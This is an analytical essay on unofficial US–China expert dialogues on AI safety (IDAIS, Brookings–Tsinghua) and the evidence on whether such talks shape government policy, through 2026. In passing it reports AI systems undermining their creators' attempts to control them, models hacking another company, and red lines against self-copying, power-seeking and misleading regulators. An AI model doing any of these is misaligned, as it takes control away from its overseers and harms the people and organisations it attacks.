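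They think there is still plenty that experts can safely discuss:

- how developers assess a model's risks before release, and how they let outsiders audit it or try to make it misbehave
- what each country has learned from regulating AI, and which risks need international agreements
- red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that an AI system should never be allowed to have
- how to keep dangerous AI out of other hands, for instance through norms about what researchers publish
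- how an accident or misuse could become a catastrophe
- safety methods that add little to a system's abilities, such as ways to detect abnormal behaviour or stop a system from seeking too much influence
- tests for abilities that would help a misaligned AI system evade human oversight

Experts can discuss most of these without revealing unpublished details of how any particular system works. But the list leaves out some techniques that might prevent accidents, and Guest and Williams do not try to say how much safety is worth giving up to avoid leaks.

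Track II is probably a minor route for leaks. In 2026, according to NPR, the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of "distilling" leading American models, which means training their own models on the American ones' outputs. A company that can do this at scale has less to gain from a conversation about audits. Guest and colleagues also warn that participants might leave a safety meeting more excited about powerful AI than worried by it. They suggest avoiding discussion of military applications, which tends to make people think about who is ahead. But that would exclude much of what a national security dialogue is meant to cover.

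### What researchers have measured

The most rigorous studies examine effects on participants. Malhotra and Liyanage (2005), in *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts*, compared people who had attended a four-day workshop in Sri Lanka with two control groups. A year later, the participants still showed more empathy towards the other ethnic group, and they gave more money to help its poor children. The donations are more convincing than the questionnaire answers because donating meant giving up money.

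Other experiments have been less encouraging. USIP reports that a reconciliation exercise in another Sri Lankan study, a randomised experiment at the University of Colombo, may have had little effect on attitudes, partly because the programme was short. Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment by Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren in which contact between members of religious groups in conflict barely reduced prejudice, although it made people more generous and less likely to discriminate. They also report that gains sometimes reverse after participants go home, especially if the conflict continues. A 2006 meta-analysis found an average correlation of −0.215 between contact and prejudice, so contact accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in prejudice. Founders Pledge declines to rely on this research, even though it would benefit from a strong result.

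It is right not to, because American and Chinese AI experts are in a very different position. Their governments have real conflicts of interest, which would remain even if every delegate came home with empathy for the other side. The workshops are some evidence that a meeting can have a lasting effect on the people who attend, but they provide almost no evidence on whether a ministry will listen to those people.

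Çuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, compared four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives, on water and on Jerusalem, and traced what passed from them into official negotiations and policy. They influenced the process of negotiation more than its outcome. She found successful transfer to an outcome only once, when the participants pursued transfer effectively, the negotiators were open to outside information and there was political will. Transfer was less effective when people and ideas reached the official talks from only one side. Four initiatives in one conflict are too few to establish a general success rate, but they resemble expert talks between governments much more than a peace workshop does. Fisher and colleagues describe most other evidence on transfer as single case studies.

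*The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (Böhmelt, 2010) statistically compared the results of official, unofficial and combined mediation across a large number of conflicts. Official mediation tended to be the most effective, because it had more leverage and resources, but official and unofficial mediation together could do better than either alone. Founders Pledge gives the combination's advantage over official mediation as a factor of 1.2, and calls this weak evidence.

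Mediators do not choose conflicts at random, so Böhmelt used a Heckman selection model, which estimates both which conflicts attract mediation and how effective the mediation is. This addresses only part of the problem, because unofficial groups may also prefer to join official efforts that already look promising. Combining official and unofficial efforts would then seem more effective than it is.

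His results apply only loosely to the United States and China. As a third party, a mediator can sometimes offer aid or apply pressure to get a settlement, but nobody has that kind of leverage over both countries, and most Track II dialogues between them are not meant to settle a war. Kaye's cases are a better match, since they include nuclear-armed rivals and subjects such as missile tests, but many of those dialogues depended on Western organisers and money, and participants sometimes distrusted the ideas as foreign.

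### Only with willing governments?

Scott Kennedy's view that Track II needs some support from both governments fits these findings better than either enthusiasm or dismissal does. He told NPR this in September 2026, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington, and added that the talks could provide "a sort of road map" of how each side might react in different scenarios.

The one case in which Çuhadar found successful transfer to an outcome required political will. Kaye found dialogues somewhat more effective in South Asia than in the Middle East, where the lack of progress in official Arab–Israeli talks had also held back the unofficial ones. Paffenholz and Hashem found that transfer in Yemen and Syria had largely failed, mainly because official talks had stalled. One participant in the Syrian talks told them, "If there is no track one, it is difficult to see the end product."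 David Capie found that transfer in South East Asia was most likely in times of change, when decision-makers were looking for new ideas.

These researchers studied different regions and mostly agree, which is some evidence for their view. But it is easy, in hindsight, to judge whether a government was willing by whether the dialogue succeeded. A fair test would be to record each government's attitude before the dialogue begins and then check which dialogues had an effect.

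It also matters when governments have to be willing. If Kennedy's condition applies from the first meeting, the Inter-Tajik Dialogue counts against it, because it began a year before official negotiations and helped bring them about. Fisher and colleagues report that some scholars think problem-solving dialogues work best at this stage, when people can develop ideas without committing anyone. The evidence better fits a looser condition, that governments must be willing by the time they decide. Under that condition, experts could usefully prepare ideas while official relations are bad, although Kaye points out that unofficial talks are hardest to arrange then.

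The looser condition makes failure harder to recognise, since an idea that nobody has taken up may still be adopted later. After a truce in Yemen in spring 2022, organisers there tried again to make the main Track II initiatives support the UN envoy's work. In Syria the official talks never produced a settlement, and the government that the unofficial talks were meant to influence fell in December 2024.

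## The US–China dialogues on AI, and whether the Cold War model fits them

American and Chinese experts began discussing AI in unofficial meetings around 2018, about six years before their governments did so officially. Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, counted eight Track 1.5 or Track II dialogues on AI between China and Western countries from 2022 to early 2024, but only two focused on the safety of the most advanced systems. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue are among the best documented. IDAIS convenes famous scientists, who publish what they agree on, while the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue convenes security experts and former officials, who publish little and hope to be useful to their governments.

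### IDAIS: scientists who publish

Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first IDAIS meeting, which brought them together with colleagues at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang, of Tsinghua University, is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. According to IDAIS, the participants called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance. The call was general enough for almost anyone to sign. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the meetings, takes no money from corporate AI labs.

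The Beijing meeting of March 2024 was more specific. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the participants explicitly took the Cold War as their model, writing that coordination between scientists and governments had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". They proposed five red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
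- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

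Some of these lines are easier to apply than others. A regulator could test whether a model can copy itself, but it is hard to say when a system's influence has grown "unduly". To enforce them, the scientists wanted governments to register the largest models and training runs, and developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. Countries whose rules fell short in an international audit would lose access to global markets. The scientists also asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

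The day after the discussions, they presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The organisers write that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", which is encouraging but not a commitment.

In Venice that September, the group called AI safety a "global public good", meaning that every country benefits from it whoever provides it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three proposals. National safety authorities would report AI incidents to one another and agree on emergency plans, with an international body to coordinate them. Developers of powerful models would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument that the design is safe, and let independent auditors check it. Governments and philanthropists would fund research into how states could verify safety claims, including those made by other states. The scientists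 asked governments to keep these efforts separate from their competition over AI's capabilities.

Participants in the Shanghai meeting of July 2025, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, wrote that some existing AI systems had already shown both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. This was one of the dangers named in Beijing. They called for safety tests before and after release, and for red lines that an international body could help verify. They again took their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. Shanghai is the latest meeting that IDAIS lists.

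### Brookings–Tsinghua: former officials who keep quiet

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy started their dialogue in 2019 and had held nine meetings in neutral countries by February 2024. Money came from the Minderoo Foundation and from the Berggruen Institute, which later helped host IDAIS in Venice. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, written in early 2024, reports several shared understandings. Armed forces should use AI weapons in accordance with international law, which requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. Humans should exercise appropriate oversight or control over such weapons, and must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

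The teams also began publishing a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich, they discussed its first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They compared definitions that each government's agencies had already published rather than negotiating common ones. The work is modest, but it addresses misunderstandings that do occur in such meetings. Shanahan recalls in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* that Americans and Chinese were "talking past each other" about lethal autonomous weapons until both sides put their definitions in writing.

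The group that met in Thailand in May 2024 had gone into more practical detail. In one exercise, a weapon belonging to an imaginary "Green-Land" or "Blue-Land" kills the other country's pilot because an algorithm fails. Participants concluded that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the two countries had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and transparency. They therefore started writing guidelines for testing military AI and investigating accidents. A former senior US official in the group, who spoke anonymously, considers this work the group's main contribution, since the Chinese had wanted to discuss broad principles. The official also recalls that a Chinese official appalled the Americans by proposing a "75% safety level", possibly as a joke.

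Other organisers include the National Committee on U.S.–China Relations and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, according to NPR. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, also convenes Track II dialogues, according to the author note to Singer and Munga (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

In the summer of 2026, Edelman and a Tsinghua counterpart, Xiao Qian, spoke publicly at a United Nations conference in Geneva about their dialogue. In Brookings' account, Edelman says both countries fear that terrorists or other non-state groups will use AI for hacking or to make biological weapons. He was struck to hear from Beijing that the technology was moving faster than even the Chinese government could follow.

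### Did the dialogues influence Biden and Xi?

At the Woodside summit in November 2023, Biden and Xi endorsed official talks on AI. The anonymous former official told DefenseScoop that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the summit's seven main results without Track II, because officials had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. This is plausible because the American team was in contact with the government. It met Pentagon officials before the Thailand session and planned to report back afterwards, and the former official described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer".

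But by November 2023 officials had other reasons to raise AI with their leaders. ChatGPT had been public for a year, and both governments had attended the British AI Safety Summit two weeks earlier. The former official had taken part in the dialogue and was guessing at what people still in government would have done without it. Testimony from someone who drew up the Woodside agenda would be stronger evidence.

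The official talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. Hass calls them "shambolic" and says that the diplomats had not prepared and that the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what the meeting would achieve. He was not in government at the time, so this is probably second-hand, but the Biden administration never held another round. The failure casts some doubt on the claim about Woodside. Brookings' dialogue had been running for five years, and only weeks before the official talks Brookings had suggested topics for them, including military AI and attacks on critical infrastructure. Even if unofficial talks helped put AI on the leaders' agenda, they did not get the two governments to agree on what to discuss.

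Six months later, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan's claim that years of unofficial talks made this possible has better support, because Brookings had already published the same principle as one that the American and Chinese teams in its Track II dialogue both accepted.

The evidence does not show that the meetings caused the agreement. The US government did not need persuading, since the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions about nuclear use. It is unclear why China agreed, and Shanahan's statement to NPR includes no evidence from the Chinese side. The promise was also easy to make, since neither leader would want a machine to start a nuclear war and neither has to let the other inspect its command system. The dialogues may well have shown Washington that Beijing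 could accept such a promise, but Shanahan goes too far in saying that the agreement was "only possible" because of them.

### What the governments did in 2026

Official talks did not resume until Trump and Xi agreed to restart them at their May 2026 meeting in Beijing. The Wire China lists three AI topics that American media had reported for the summit: unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state groups. Experts had discussed all three unofficially for years. Asked which guardrails he had in mind, Trump said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026).

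The governments had a more immediate reason to talk. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted before the summit that new models such as Claude Mythos had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was warning of large-scale attacks on banks. Carnegie expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. Officials who fear attacks on their country's banks have little need of a Track II dialogue to learn that AI is dangerous, but they may still need one for ideas about how to respond.

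In September, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), China's commerce ministry called this round the countries' first dialogue on AI. After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's term for AI. The official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) say only that the two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits".

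The incident channel resembles what IDAIS proposed in Venice two years earlier, and it would be useful in the accident scenario that the Thailand group rehearsed. But Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI, asked the UN Security Council for incident reporting that same week, and governments have used hotlines for nuclear crises since the 1960s. Bessent could have got the idea from any of these or thought of it himself.

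A few days after the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord among six American technology companies, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). On 19 November, he met Xi again in Shenzhen and told NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That week he also vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026).

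Bessent described a more definite result, saying both leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would extend the 2024 nuclear pledge to other weapons, and it is close to what the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed by early 2024. However, China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only a general call from Xi to keep AI under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how the pledge will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

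The two governments had set the next session of their AI dialogue for November, but neither the Reuters report nor Xinhua's mentions a session. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

None of these announcements commits either government to any of the five IDAIS red lines. Xi's reported agreements with Biden and Trump are on military subjects, which the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue covers. One reason may be that governments control their own armed forces, while most of the red lines would restrict what companies build.

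### Who can promise what

Nuclear weapons belonged to governments, so a treaty between governments could limit them directly. Edelman points out that AI is largely "a private sector invention" and that no state has a monopoly on it. If the United States and China agreed that no AI system should copy itself, the agreement would have little effect until each country imposed the rule on its own companies, and Trump has shown little wish to impose it on American ones.

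On the other hand, companies can join the dialogues. The chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, signed the Beijing red lines, and a researcher from Anthropic signed the Venice statement. Such people can change how their companies work without waiting for a treaty. Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Still, a company that holds back alone may fall behind its competitors, so lasting restraint probably needs governments. The objection is much weaker for military AI, where armed forces decide how to use the technology no matter who built it.

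### Chips and bad faith

Unlike the ABM Treaty, which put the same limits on the United States and the Soviet Union, American export controls restrict only China's access to advanced chips. This makes it harder for Chinese participants to take American safety proposals at face value. Beran told NPR that fear of "chokepoints" and of "being held back" makes AI one of the hardest subjects to discuss. In September 2026, American companies called for a global agreement to slow the most advanced AI. The proposal was not well received in China, where it could easily look like a way for the United States to keep its lead.

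McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the chip controls could make talks work. He does not expect Beijing to negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and he recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure on chips. If he is right, the Venice scientists were asking Washington to give up its best leverage when they asked it to separate safety from competition.

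Events in 2026 don't clearly support either view. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that Washington had eased some chip controls around the time of the May summit, when the leaders agreed to resume talks. But Washington tightened controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, where the leaders still discussed AI. The chip dispute has not stopped the talks, though it may be one reason they have produced so little.

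### Verification

Before the Beijing summit, Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) argued that neither the United States nor China can easily call for restraint in AI-enabled hacking while both are testing what their own models can do. The Cold War superpowers also kept building missiles while they negotiated limits on them, so this does not by itself set AI apart. The more important difference is that the superpowers could count each other's missile launchers from satellites. A satellite can also find a large data centre, but it cannot show what its computers are training or whether the resulting model would deceive its developers.

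The scientists who met in Venice hoped to solve this with outside audits, record-keeping software, and devices built into AI chips. The chip devices are much like the black boxes of 1962, which never satisfied the US government, so the test ban left out the explosions they were meant to detect. By that precedent, the first AI agreements would cover what is easy to check, such as declarations of very large training runs, or what governments are willing to promise without checks, as with the nuclear pledge. Amodei proposed to the Security Council that countries proceed in a similar order, starting with small commitments that all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and developing verification afterwards.

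### Can repeated meetings keep up?

The argument against missile defence led to a treaty eight years after American scientists first raised it with Soviet colleagues. AI changes much faster than missiles did. In March 2024, IDAIS participants proposed red lines against deception and cyberattacks. Sixteen months later they were describing systems that already undermined human control, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Meanwhile, the Brookings and Tsinghua teams needed nine meetings to reach the first six terms of their glossary.

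Defenders can answer that a principle such as human control over nuclear weapons does not go out of date with each new model, and that a group whose members already know each other can take up a new danger quickly. The Thailand group was planning work on AI and biological weapons in 2024, two years before Edelman named it as a shared concern of both countries. Official talks were even slower, with a two-year gap after Geneva. But this defence is stronger for broad principles than for technical standards, such as the group's testing guidelines, which may need rewriting whenever the systems change.

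### Who is in the room

The case that Pugwash influenced the ABM Treaty depends on physicists who understood the weapons and had the trust of their own leaders. Brookings describes its two teams as "national security technology experts", so people who know about security may outnumber those who build AI. This imbalance would be a serious weakness if the teams had to judge whether a test can detect that a model is deceiving its examiners. It matters less for preventing an accident between two air forces. Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, knows more about preventing such accidents than most computer scientists do.

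IDAIS includes many AI scientists and also invites people who know government, such as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. But its access to officials seems uneven. The organisers describe meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but no equivalent meeting in Washington. One-sided access also weakened transfer in the Israeli–Palestinian talks that Çuhadar studied.
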